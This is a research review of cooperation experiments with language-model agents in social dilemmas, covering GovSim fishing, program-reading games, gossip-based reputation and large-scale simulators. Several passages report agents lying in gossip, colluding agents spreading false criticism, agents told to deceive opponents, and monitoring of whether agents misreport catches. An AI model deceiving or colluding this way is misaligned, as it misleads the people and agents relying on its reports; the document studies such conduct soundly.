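|---|---|---|---|
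| Whose past is visible | A player's own games | Everyone's games | Judging a stranger by its record |
| Detail of group results | Totals | Each player's action | Singling out a free-rider |
| Identity | Anonymous opponents | Names or fixed labels | Repaying a particular player |
| Number of rounds | Unstated or random | Known | Defecting near the end |
| Memory | The last few rounds | The whole history | Counting offences over a long period |
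| Messages | None, or private ones | Public ones | Joint plans and warnings to others |

In PettingZoo, settings for information and communication belong in the code that produces each player's observation. With language models, they go into the prompt, where a single line can easily reveal information that the player isn't supposed to have.

### One round, seen two ways

Take the public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 2. Ana, Ben and Cal contribute and Dee does not, so the contributors earn 1.5 points each and Dee earns 2.5. A full record shows Ana who did what. A record of totals shows her only that three of the four players contributed. The two views allow different strategies:

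| Strategy for Ana | Full record | Totals only |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute if at least two others did last round | Possible | Possible |
| Stop for good once anyone fails to contribute | Possible | Possible |
| Copy Ben's last move | Possible | Impossible |
| Stop once the same player has free-ridden twice | Possible | Impossible |
| Refuse to join a group with Dee, if the rules allow it | Possible | Impossible |

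If three players contribute again in the next round, Ana cannot tell from the totals alone whether Dee free-rode again or Ben did this time.

Even if the total were hidden as well, Ana could work it out from her own payoff. A contributor in this game earns half a point for each player who contributes, so one who earns 1.5 points knows that three players contributed. In the collective risk game, players can tell from their payoffs only whether enough players contributed.

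Names are also of limited use in the basic public goods game, because a player who withholds contributions hurts the whole group. If Ana punishes Dee by no longer contributing, Ben and Cal each lose half a point, just as Dee does. A full record matters more when players can also fine someone, exclude them or choose their partners.

Willis and colleagues show players only totals, not each opponent's moves, because they want to model anonymous agents. They note that reputation and tit-for-tat are harder to apply in games with many players. Totals also make strategies easier to test. Over seven rounds with three opponents, a strategy can face 5,461 different histories of totals, few enough to test them all. If it saw each opponent's moves separately, there would be 299,593.

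### GovSim: fishing and talking

GovSim, the simulation that Rehm extended, adds open discussion to a common-pool resource game. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced it with five agents, all running on the same language model, who share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month proceeds as follows:

1. Each agent privately chooses how many tons to catch.
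2. The code removes all the catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time.
3. A moderator announces what each agent caught. Researchers can switch this off to see whether agents lie about their catches.
4. The agents talk in a group chat, and each then notes what it wants to remember.
5. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses for good.

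The prompt explains the growth rule and instructs agents to maximise their income over many months. It omits that the simulation stops after 12 months, so agents cannot plan to empty the lake in the final month.

With a stock of h, a total catch of x is sustainable if 2(h − x) ≥ h, so the group can take up to half the stock. From a full lake, that is 50 tons a month, or 10 tons for each agent.

Survival time is the number of months the resource lasts, up to 12, and the survival rate is the share of runs that reach 12. Neither measures how well a group uses the lake, since agents who never fished would get a perfect score on both. Piatti and colleagues therefore also report efficiency, which is the total catch divided by the 600 tons a group could take sustainably in 12 months. A group that empties the lake at once catches 100 tons, so its efficiency is 17%. Over-use is the share of individual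 choices that exceed the sustainable limit.

Two other versions use the same arithmetic, but in one, shepherds share a pasture, and in the other, factory owners pollute a river. Across all three versions, only five of the models tested ever made a resource last 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53% of its runs. Stronger models have since replaced all of them.

Most of the weaker models used up the resource in the first month. Because the discussion comes after the harvest, these groups had no chance to agree on a limit beforehand. Letting agents talk before the first harvest would test more fairly whether discussion can help them.

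#### What happened without discussion

Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. Over-use rose by about 22 percentage points, and they conclude that communication is critical for cooperation. The effect on survival is much less clear. The table shows average survival in months, first with discussion and then without it.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
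|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-110B | 6.6, 10.2 | 3.2, 4.4 | 3.6, 3.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6, 10.5 | 10.2, 2.3 | 1.0, 3.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12, 12 | 2.0, 2.8 | 5.8, 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 12, 12 | 6.6, 4.0 | 9.2, 2.4 |

Without discussion, survival time fell in five of the twelve cases, rose in five and stayed the same in two. The average fell by about one month, but the change was not statistically significant. In the fishery, survival time did not fall for any model. GPT-4o's over-use rose from almost nothing to 32% of choices, yet the lake still lasted all 12 months, since one agent can take more than its share if others take less. Discussion seems to have made agents stick more closely to equal limits, but whether it saves the resource apparently depends on the model and the scenario.

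A repeat of this test should remove the chat but keep the moderator's announcement. Otherwise agents lose both the discussion and the record of who caught what, and researchers cannot separate the effects of the two.

The conversations were mostly about limits. GPT-4 Turbo sorted the messages into categories. On average across the published figures, 62% were negotiation, 36% were information sharing, and about 1% were attempts to excuse or punish someone's behaviour. These shares are approximate, because a human checker agreed with the more detailed labels 72% of the time.

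#### "What if everybody does that?"

Piatti and colleagues also tried a hint based on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the fish population would shrink next month if everyone caught more than the current sustainable limit, which the code filled in as a number of tons. Average survival rose by four months and efficiency by 24 percentage points.

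The hint gives agents both a moral idea and the answer to a calculation, so either could explain the improvement. In a separate test, Llama 3 70B calculated the fishery's limit correctly every time when told to assume equal catches. Yet without the hint, its groups emptied the lake in the first month, while with it they survived all 12 months in every run. This suggests that the model could do the arithmetic but did not use it unprompted. In the pasture, though, the same model was right 97% of the time and the hint did not help. A cleaner experiment would give some agents only the number and others only the appeal to everyone's behaviour.

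#### What held up in 2025

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiments with eight of the original models and three runs per condition. They first had to repair the setup, because the public code relied on outdated packages and some configuration files did not work. Piatti and colleagues later fixed those files.

Curvo and colleagues reproduced two main findings. Among the original models they retested, only GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o sustained the lake for 12 months without the hint. DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, also did so. The hint again made a large difference for some weaker models, adding 11 months for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Llama 3 8B, but both Llama 2 models still failed in the first month. The study did not repeat the test without discussion, so it adds no evidence about the weakest of the original conclusions.

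The experiments did provide evidence that talking can change an agent's behaviour. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o mini agents emptied the lake in the first month. When one such agent joined four running on DeepSeek-V3, it took 20 tons in the first month, heard the others propose a limit of 10, and agreed to it. These groups survived in all three runs. Groups with two GPT-4o mini agents survived in one run out of three, and groups with three never survived. When more agents overfished, too few fish were left by the time they could hear the proposal.

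### Games in which programs read each other

In a program-reading game, also called an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses a move. The code shows a player's strategy directly, whereas past actions are only indirect evidence of it.

Letting programs read each other's code can make cooperation stable even in a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and earn 3 points each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1 point, so neither player gains by switching. This is a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of moves. It is fragile because an extra blank line in one program would make both defect. More flexible programs try to predict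 what the other code will do.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict a strategy's behavior from its code. Their SPARC benchmark contains 239 strategies from Axelrod-Python. For each one, the model predicts whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Running the strategy gives the correct answer. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time on the original code. Asking other models to reason step by step greatly improved their accuracy, with Mistral Small rising from 40% to 80%. Models did worse on strategies that make random choices.

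SPARC tests only part of what a player needs to know. Tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates get the same label, but only the second is safe to exploit.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the open model Kimi-K2 write programs for a series of ten matches, each ten rounds long. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one and see the results so far. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one.

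Readable code did not guarantee cooperation. Agents with the deceptive goal tried to exploit opponents most often, but did little better than them. In the prisoner's dilemma, programs became simpler over time and often resembled tit-for-tat. Replicator dynamics, applied to the average payoffs, gave two stable outcomes in that game, one with only honest cooperators and one with only deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

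It is also unclear how much the agents used their opponents' code. Their programs analysed it most in the first match and much less afterwards. GPT-4o classified only 10% of later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one, so agents were still responding to each other between matches. But they could see both past results and past code, and either could have prompted the changes. Repeating the matches with the code hidden would show what effect reading it had.

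### Gossip as a source of reputation

In CoopEval, the code gives each player an accurate record of its new partner's behaviour. Gossip is less reliable, because the players write the records themselves and can lie. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALIGN, an open framework for testing whether gossip can still support cooperation.

Their main experiment uses the donation game, in which a donor can give up 1 point so that another player gains 5. Players alternate between giving and receiving, and no pair meets twice, so a recipient can never return a donation. When gossip is enabled, the recipient then posts a message to everyone about what the donor did, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

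Suppose players give only to those whom nobody has reported for refusing. Let c be the cost of giving, b the benefit of receiving, and γ the weight a player puts on its next encounter relative to the current one. A donor who gives now and keeps a good name can expect

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

A donor who refuses saves the cost but receives nothing later, for a total of 0. Giving is therefore worthwhile if γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here. Without gossip, nobody else learns what the donor did, and refusing is the only equilibrium. Refusing is also the only equilibrium if players know which round is last, even when everyone can see every action.

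Each run had nine agents and 36 decisions, one for each pair, with each agent acting as donor four times. Zhu and colleagues ran each condition five times and set γ to 0.99. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which the donor gave.

| Model | No gossip, open-ended | Gossip, open-ended | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 |
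| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 |

Gossip increased giving for every model in the open-ended game. When the last round was known, most models stopped giving, as the theory predicts, but GPT-4o mini kept giving. When γ was only 0.1, too low to make giving worthwhile, GPT-4o mini still gave every time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning never gave. A model can therefore have a high cooperation rate whether it responds well to incentives or hardly at all.

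The close match with theory may be partly due to the prompts, which describe the agent as rational and far-sighted and can include advice on finding an equilibrium, such as working backwards from a known last round. Zhu and colleagues report that this advice helped some weaker models but was not the main cause of cooperation. In the open-ended game, agents are told that play continues indefinitely and that no pair meets twice, but nine agents run out of new partners after 36 meetings. An agent that knew the size of the group could work out that the game had to end.

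#### Lies and short signals

Some of the gossip was false. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused to give, and a Qwen agent condemned a donor that had given. Zhu and colleagues added two colluding agents that always refused to give, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders because they compared the messages with their own experience.

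Replacing the messages with a 0 or a 1 sharply reduced cooperation when agents had no agreed meaning for the signals. A more useful comparison removed this ambiguity by telling agents that 1 was positive and 0 negative, and several models still cooperated less than with full messages. Unlike a single digit, a sentence can explain why the sender disapproves and what others should do about it.

The benefit was less consistent in other games. In a market game, sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning chose high quality 11% of the time without public reviews and 99% of the time with them. In an investment game, agents running on Kimi-K2 invested nothing, with or without gossip.

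ALIGN's messages reach everyone at once, but in RepuNet, the system in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), an agent first decides whether to gossip and then chooses one listener. News can therefore spread unevenly, and a false rumour may reach some players long before anyone contradicts it. Telling one listener at a time is closer to ordinary gossip, but the researcher also has to record who has heard what.

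### Wording is information too

A game's name and story can give a language model information that is not in the rules. Familiar terms can suggest cooperation or lead the model to repeat a remembered answer, so CoopEval used neutral labels for the actions, as did Tonini and Galke.

In GovSim, changing the story changed the outcome even though the arithmetic stayed the same. GPT-4 Turbo's groups survived all five fishery runs but none of the five pasture runs. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only fish, while the pasture requires agents to relate sheep to grass. If so, changing the story also changes how hard the problem is to understand.

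Curvo and colleagues turned the fishery into a shared house where agents spend effort removing rubbish before it piles up, a version they describe as mathematically equivalent. Of the 11 models they tried in both, eight survived every run in the house and three did in the fishery. The researchers point to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid losses than to make gains. Agents in the house also discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery, perhaps because people often write about taking turns with chores. A simpler possible explanation is that some weak models tend to answer with large numbers, which means taking too many fish in the fishery but removing plenty of rubbish in the house.

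Neutral names are easiest to test in SPARC, because renaming parts of a program does not change how the program behaves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed comments from the code and replaced descriptive names such as "TitForTat" with generic ones. In a harder version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

| Model | Original code | Strategy names replaced | All names replaced |
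|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, step by step | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |

The strongest models lost few points, so they were probably following the logic of the code and not just recognising famous strategies. GPT-4.1 Nano lost 13 points. Understanding a program is a different task from choosing a move, so these results do not show that neutral labels would leave a model's own choices unchanged.

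Even with neutral labels, a model may recognize the game from its payoffs, or prefer whichever option comes first. Researchers can check for the second problem by swapping the labels in half of the runs. Neutral labels also remove information that an agent would normally have, which matters if researchers want to know how it would manage a real fishery. Running the same payoffs with neutral labels and with several stories would show how far a result depends on the wording.

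## How can a simulation reach hundreds of agents or more?

Most of the language-model games described so far had ten players or fewer, mainly because of cost. In an all-pairs tournament, n agents play n(n − 1)/2 matches, so ten times as many agents play about a hundred times as many matches. If a language model chooses every move, a 20-round match between two players takes 40 model calls. The number of calls grows more slowly if the agents all play in one large group or are split into many small ones, because each agent then needs only one call per round.

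| Agents | Pairs | Calls if every pair plays 20 rounds | Calls if each agent plays 20 rounds in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,800 | 200 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 198,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 19,980,000 | 20,000 |

Han and colleagues paid less than $160 for the 200,000 decisions in their study of payoff scales, or at most 0.08 cents each. At that price, the all-pairs tournament among 1,000 agents would cost up to $16,000.

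Researchers can't test every combination of agents in a large simulation, since 512 agents can form about 2.8 billion groups of four. They instead let each agent play in a few randomly drawn groups, but a large simulation still needs many model calls. *GenWorld* (2026), which presents a simulator of city life, calculates that 200,000 residents who each make a decision every 15 minutes would need about 19 million calls per simulated day. *CityReal* (2026) reports that costs in another city simulator rise roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Costs can rise faster if each prompt lists every other player's last move, because the prompts get longer as the group grows.

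Researchers get around these costs in three main ways. They run thousands of copies of a simple game at once, spread model calls over many machines and leave some agents idle, or have the model write its strategy once as a program.

### Thousands of games on one graphics processor

Learning algorithms need no language-model calls, but they may need a billion steps of practice. Traditionally, the game runs on a computer's central processor while the agents' neural networks train on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs the same calculation on many numbers at once. Copying data between the two takes time. JAX, a numerical library from Google, can translate Python code so that both the game and the training run on the GPU. One of its functions converts code written for a single game to run thousands of copies in parallel.

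Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *JaxMARL*, used JAX to rewrite popular multi-agent environments. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, did the same for nine social-dilemma environments, mostly from Melting Pot. Both teams measured how many steps per second the environments can run when agents move at random:

| Environment | Original, one copy | JAX version, one copy | JAX version, many copies |
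|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game (JaxMARL) | 20,000 | 4,700 | 40 million (10,000 copies) |
| Coins (SocialJax) | 12,000 | 2,000 | 3.4 million (4,096 copies) |
| Clean Up (SocialJax) | 2,700 | 1,100 | 610,000 (4,096 copies) |

A single copy of each game runs slower in JAX than in its original version, so the speedup comes entirely from running many copies at once. In JaxMARL's Coin Game, each of the 10,000 copies runs almost as fast as it would alone. In SocialJax's Clean Up, the GPU is closer to its limit, and going from 1,024 copies to 4,096 raises the total speed by only about 40%.

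The published speed-ups for training range from 14 to 40,000 because the researchers compared different things:

| Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| One training run in a simple particle game, JaxMARL against older libraries | 14 times |
| One training run in a battle game, JaxMARL against the StarCraft original | Up to 31 times |
| Many runs at once in the battle game, JaxMARL against the StarCraft original | 40,000 times |
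| Many runs at once in the particle game, JaxMARL against single runs in an older library | 12,500 or 21,500 times per run, depending on the algorithm |
| Training in Coins, SocialJax against Melting Pot 2.0 | 50 to 400 times |
| Training in Clean Up, SocialJax against Melting Pot 2.0 | 50 to 140 times |

The figure of 21,500 is based on the average time per run. JaxMARL finished 1,024 runs together in 198 seconds, or about a fifth of a second each, while the older library took 70 minutes for one run. The speedup is far smaller for someone who needs only one run, but a study with many random seeds and settings can easily need hundreds of runs.

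Some of these comparisons overstate the gains from the new libraries. JaxMARL's battle game is a simplified imitation of StarCraft with different opponents and dynamics. Guo and colleagues ran SocialJax and Melting Pot on the same machine, with one A100 GPU and 14 processor cores. A billion steps of Coins took about 3 hours in SocialJax and either 150 or 1,300 hours in Melting Pot, depending on the training library. But SocialJax agents see a small grid of numbers, while Melting Pot agents see colour images, so part of the speedup probably comes from the simpler environment.

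The extra speed makes thorough experiments practical. Guo and colleagues trained agents in all nine environments with five degrees of reward sharing, from keeping everything to sharing everything equally. In Clean Up, the total reward was 0 when agents kept their own rewards and 970 when they shared everything. It was highest, at 1,780, when each agent counted another agent's point as half of one of its own. Full sharing may do worse than partial sharing because an agent can no longer easily tell which of its own actions earned rewards.

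To check whether each environment is a social dilemma, they compared earnings in groups with different mixes of cooperators, trained on shared rewards, and defectors, trained on individual rewards. In Clean Up, apples grew only if at least three agents cooperated, and once there were enough cooperators, a defector earned more than a cooperator did.

These libraries run more games at once, but adding agents to a single game still slows it down. With 10,000 copies, JaxMARL's battle game ran at 2.7 million steps per second with five agents on each side. With 27 agents against 30 opponents, it ran at 190,000 steps per second, 14 times slower. The method suits a population of 512 agents in groups of four, which amounts to 128 copies of a small game, but it may not suit a single game with 512 players.

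The method also makes rich environments harder to build, because programmers have to express every rule as arithmetic on arrays, usually of fixed size. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that such environments have trouble with very large observations and with a changing number of agents. A fishing game in which members starve or get expelled would need placeholders for the missing players. A faster game also hardly speeds up a simulation whose agents run on a language model, because nearly all the time is spent waiting for the model's replies.

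### Spreading model calls over many machines

AgentSociety, an open-source simulator from Tsinghua University, shortens the wait by letting agents send their requests in parallel. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulates a city in which more than 10,000 agents travel, work, shop and talk to one another. The paper reports 5 million interactions, or about 500 per agent per simulated day. This figure includes exchanges with the simulated city, such as looking up a route, which need no language model.

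Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents*, describe the machinery. At first, large runs used up the computer's memory and its network ports, of which there are at most 65,535. The team solved this by putting agents into batches that share one process and one set of connections. They then timed rounds of the simulation with Qwen2.5 7B, a small 2024 model, on 24 GPUs. The table shows the fastest batch setting for each population:

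| Agents | Successful model calls per round | Seconds per round | Calls per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 996 | 13 | 75 |
| 3,000 | 2,978 | 29 | 103 |
| 10,000 | 9,886 | 81 | 121 |
| 30,000 | 29,870 | 252 | 119 |

Each agent needed about one call per round, so parallel requests reduced the waiting but not the number of calls. Beyond 10,000 agents, the speed levelled off at about 120 calls per second, which suggests that the GPUs had reached their limit. More batches did not always help. With 16 batches, about 15% of calls failed and needed retrying at 3,000 agents, and the whole run failed at 30,000. If a call keeps failing during a game, the code needs a rule for the player that has not chosen, as it does for an illegal move.

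At these speeds, 10,000 agents could play a 20-round game in under half an hour if their prompts were as short as those in the test, which averaged about 350 tokens (pieces of words). However, AgentSociety was built to simulate daily life, not games. Its agents act independently and respond to messages as they arrive, whereas in a simultaneous game all agents must wait for the slowest reply before starting the next round. The researcher would also have to add the payoffs. Piao and colleagues note that agents in their simulated economy receive wages, but that it doesn't model unemployment or negotiation between workers and firms, which is where much of the strategic conflict would be.

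Concordia is harder to scale because it also uses a language model, called the game master, to judge the agents' actions. Zhang and colleagues call the game master a bottleneck in large simulations. If a single game master took one second to judge each action, 10,000 actions would take almost three hours.

### Querying only some of the agents

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates the social media platforms X and Reddit with up to a million agents. It reduces the number of calls by leaving most agents idle at any moment. Each agent has a probability of being activated for each hour of the day, and the code uses these probabilities to choose the active agents at every step, which represents three simulated minutes. Only active agents read posts and respond.

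The largest run had a million ordinary users and 196 users with many followers. It lasted 60 steps, and an ordinary user had a 1% chance of being active in each one. The expected number of activations was therefore

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 60 = 600,000

instead of the 60 million needed if everyone acted at every step. The run used Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model, and took up to a week on 24 A100 GPUs.

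With these settings, the chance that an ordinary user never became active is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so more than half of the million agents probably did nothing. This may be realistic for social media, where many people rarely post, but it does not suit a public goods game where everyone must move every round. If the code repeated each idle player's last move, 99% of the moves in a round would be repeats.

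Yang and colleagues found that results can change with scale. They gave some false posts an initial dislike, some an initial like and some neither. With 100 agents, the first rating made no visible difference to later comments, but with 10,000, posts that started with a dislike drew clearly more disagreement. A larger run also produces more comments, which makes a small effect easier to detect, so the experiment does not show that agents behave differently in large crowds.

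Other simulators use one reply for several agents. *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation* (2026) queries only representatives of groups of agents. In tests with up to 10,000 agents, this used fewer tokens than querying every agent and produced similar overall trends. A small neural network can also be trained to imitate the language model. In one test, *APS* (2026) trained such a network on 8 million replies from a run with a million agents, then used it to simulate 10 million agents. *GenWorld* works out decisions in advance and stores them in tables. It estimates that a lookup takes about a millionth of a second, compared with 0.5 to 2 seconds for a query to a small local model.

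These savings reduce individual detail, which can change the result of a game even when the average is right. Suppose four players in a collective risk game each contribute with a probability of 50%, and at least two must contribute to avert the disaster. They succeed 69% of the time if they choose independently, but only 50% of the time if all four copy one representative, although the average contribution is the same. An imitation also reproduces only what it was trained on. According to *APS*, a new language model, prompt format or population generally requires new replies and more training.

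### Writing the strategy once

The third solution reuses Axelrod's arrangement, with a language model in place of the human entrants. The model writes a program before the game starts, and the program plays without further calls to the model.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They had GPT-4o turn the descriptions into Python programs, then ran the programs in Axelrod-Python. A tournament of 75 programs has 2,775 matches. At 1,000 rounds per match, the programs make more than 5 million decisions without a model call. Against 11 standard strategies written by people, the cooperative and neutral programs did well and the aggressive ones did badly.

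Cost was only one reason for the design. Earlier research had found that language models asked for one move at a time can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. A written strategy can include code that looks for such patterns. People can also read and test the strategy before using it.

The 2026 study by Willis and colleagues, whose three games appeared at the start, extends the method to large groups. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, small models that newer ones have since overtaken. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that serves the group ("collective") and half for one that serves the player ("selfish"), with four synonyms for each. Each model wrote 512 strategies per instruction and game:

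3 models × 2 instructions × 3 games × 512 = 9,216 strategies

Each strategy took two calls, one to describe it in words and one to write the code. When code crashed, the researchers asked for a new version, but they kept code that ran and made poor choices because they wanted to measure those choices too.

In the public goods game, a typical collective strategy from Claude contributes in the first round. After that, it always contributes if at least half of its opponents did so in the previous round. If fewer than half did, its probability of contributing falls with the number who contributed. A typical selfish strategy from GPT starts by defecting. It contributes only after at least half of its opponents have done so two rounds in a row, and it stops permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half did. A group of copies of this selfish strategy would never cooperate, because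 each copy contributes only after others have.

#### How much the method saves

To study which strategies spread, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 agents that each played four games of 20 rounds per generation for 2,000 generations. One such run contains

512 × 4 × 20 × 2,000 = 81,920,000 decisions

The library of strategies took about 18,400 model calls to generate, and all the runs drew on it. The main experiment had 600 runs, with 100 for each of the three games in groups of 4 and 100 for each in groups of 64. At AgentSociety's best rate of about 120 calls per second, querying a model for every decision would take about eight days for one run and 13 years for all 600. Generating the library took one to two days, and each of the study's three analyses took a few hours on a server with 32 virtual processors.

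### What the strategies do

The first analysis measures how often each program cooperates after each of the 5,461 possible histories of a four-player, seven-round game. Because some programs make random choices, the researchers ran every program 30 times on each history. The table shows the average cooperation rates, first for collective strategies and then for selfish ones.

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
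|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68%, 8% | 79%, 19% | 51%, 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39%, 14% | 70%, 22% | 33%, 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67%, 9% | 91%, 24% | 67%, 15% |

The instructions worked as intended, but the models interpreted them differently. In the public goods game, Gemini's typical collective strategy was roughly to contribute only if all three opponents had just contributed, while Claude's and GPT's were closer to contributing if at least one had.

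These averages give the last round too much weight. The number of possible histories grows fourfold each round, so 4,096 of the 5,461 belong to round seven, when selfish strategies almost always defect. The average largely hides the fact that Gemini's selfish strategies for the public goods game cooperated far more than the other models' in every round except the last. Many of the histories would also rarely occur with real opponents.

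The researchers could also compare synonyms for the same instruction, most of which produced similar strategies. The exception was "collective" in the common-pool game, where all three models wrote strategies closer to the selfish set. A study that used only this word would have found much less difference between the two instructions.

### Mixing strategies in groups of 4 to 256

The second analysis mixes one model's collective and selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with 200 random draws for each mixture. It measures welfare efficiency, the total payoff rescaled so that 0 is the lowest total the game allows and 1 is the highest.

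In the public goods game, Gemini did best because even its selfish strategies often cooperated. Groups of Claude or GPT strategies did well if enough members had the collective instruction, but their welfare collapsed once the share of members with that instruction fell to around 40%. In groups of only GPT's selfish strategies, welfare was close to the lowest possible.

In the collective risk game, groups did best when about half their members had the collective instruction. Only half of the players need to contribute, so a fully collective group wastes contributions. Larger groups did worse when most strategies were selfish.

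A test with four players can miss problems that appear in larger groups. Gemini's common-pool strategies preserved the resource well in groups of four, whatever the mix of strategies, but with 64 players even a fully collective group reached only 50% efficiency. Fully collective groups of Claude or GPT strategies did well at every group size.

### What happens when users copy success

In the third analysis, the 512 agents stand for people who each choose a model and an instruction for their AI assistant. Each generation has four steps:

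1. The code forms random groups until every agent has played four games.
2. Each agent compares its payoff with that of one randomly chosen agent and may copy that agent's model and instruction.
3. Each agent's model and instruction each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random.
4. Any agent that has changed draws a new strategy from the matching part of the library.

The probability that an agent copies a peer follows the formula given earlier for populations of fixed size, with β = 1. The researchers rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so agents are only slightly more likely to copy a more successful peer than a less successful one. An agent copies a peer whose payoff is 0.1 higher 52.5% of the time, and one whose payoff is 0.1 lower 47.5% of the time. Differences this small take many generations to change a population.

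The table shows averages over the last 100 generations. The rows for universal defection follow from the payoff formulas.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups of 4:** welfare efficiency | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Agents with the collective instruction | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Efficiency if everyone always defected | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| **Groups of 64:** welfare efficiency | 4% | 23% | 15% |
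| Agents with the collective instruction | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Efficiency if everyone always defected | 0% | 24% | 0% |

In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games. The scores of 23% in the collective risk game and 4% in the public goods game are both about what universal defection would produce. If all 64 players defect in the collective risk game, they earn a total of 64 points per round. The lowest possible total is 33, when 31 players contribute and fall one short of the threshold, and the highest is 160, when exactly 32 contribute. Universal defection therefore scores (64 − 33)/(160 − 33), or 24%.

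In the common-pool game, an efficiency of 15% means each player earned about 10 points over 20 rounds, out of a possible 42. Groups of four reached 91%, or about 39 points per player.

#### Why did the larger groups do worse?

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups benefit from group selection. If half of the population has the collective instruction, 1 in 16 random groups of four will contain only collective agents. These groups do well, and other agents copy their members. A random group of 64 will almost never be entirely collective.

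Lucky groupings are probably not the main cause, however. Raising the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which averages out much of the luck, hardly changed efficiency in groups of four (63%, 57% and 90%). Over many games, collective and selfish agents meet the same mix of other players, so a collective agent can earn more only if its cooperation leads the others to cooperate. Each player is one of three opponents that the others observe in a group of four, but one of 63 in a group of 64, where the other programs will rarely respond to a single player's move.

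In the public goods game, the multiplier stayed at 2, so contributing cost a player a net 0.5 points in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Rescaling the payoffs removed much of this difference, so the cost rose only from 0.25 to 0.33 on the scale that determined copying. The higher cost may still explain some of the fall from 65% to 4%. The common-pool game gives cleaner evidence because the researchers increased the stock in proportion to the number of players.

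The difference between small and large groups held up when the researchers changed how strongly payoffs influence copying:

| Strength of selection (β) | Groups of 4: public goods, collective risk, common pool | Groups of 64: public goods, collective risk, common pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 71%, 67%, 83% | 19%, 26%, 24% |
| 1 | 65%, 57%, 91% | 4%, 23%, 15% |
| 4 | 49%, 56%, 94% | 1%, 24%, 8% |

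With the strongest selection, only 12% of agents in the four-player common-pool game had the collective instruction, yet efficiency was 94%. Gemini's selfish strategies had taken over, and they preserve the resource in small groups. The share of agents labelled "selfish" is therefore a poor predictor of how well a population does.

The evolutionary runs used only groups of 4 and 64, so they do not show the group size at which cooperation starts to fail. Adding groups of 8, 16 and 32 would take more computing time but no new model calls, because the programs already exist.

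### What a fixed program cannot do

The programs respond to what happens in a game, but they cannot change their own rules. If cooperation collapses in round 5, a person or a language model could try something new in round 6, but a program can do so only if its code covers that situation. The programs also cannot talk, and Willis and colleagues limited them to two actions in order to test every history.

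A more basic uncertainty is whether a model's written strategy matches what the same model would do if asked for each move. Writing a plan in advance may encourage textbook game theory. In the 2025 study, the models produced game-theoretic strategies even when the prompt described a trade negotiation and avoided the language of game theory. Researchers could compare written strategies with move-by-move play by running a few dozen small groups both ways. Asking for each move in a four-player game of 20 rounds takes only 80 calls, so 50 games would take 4,000.

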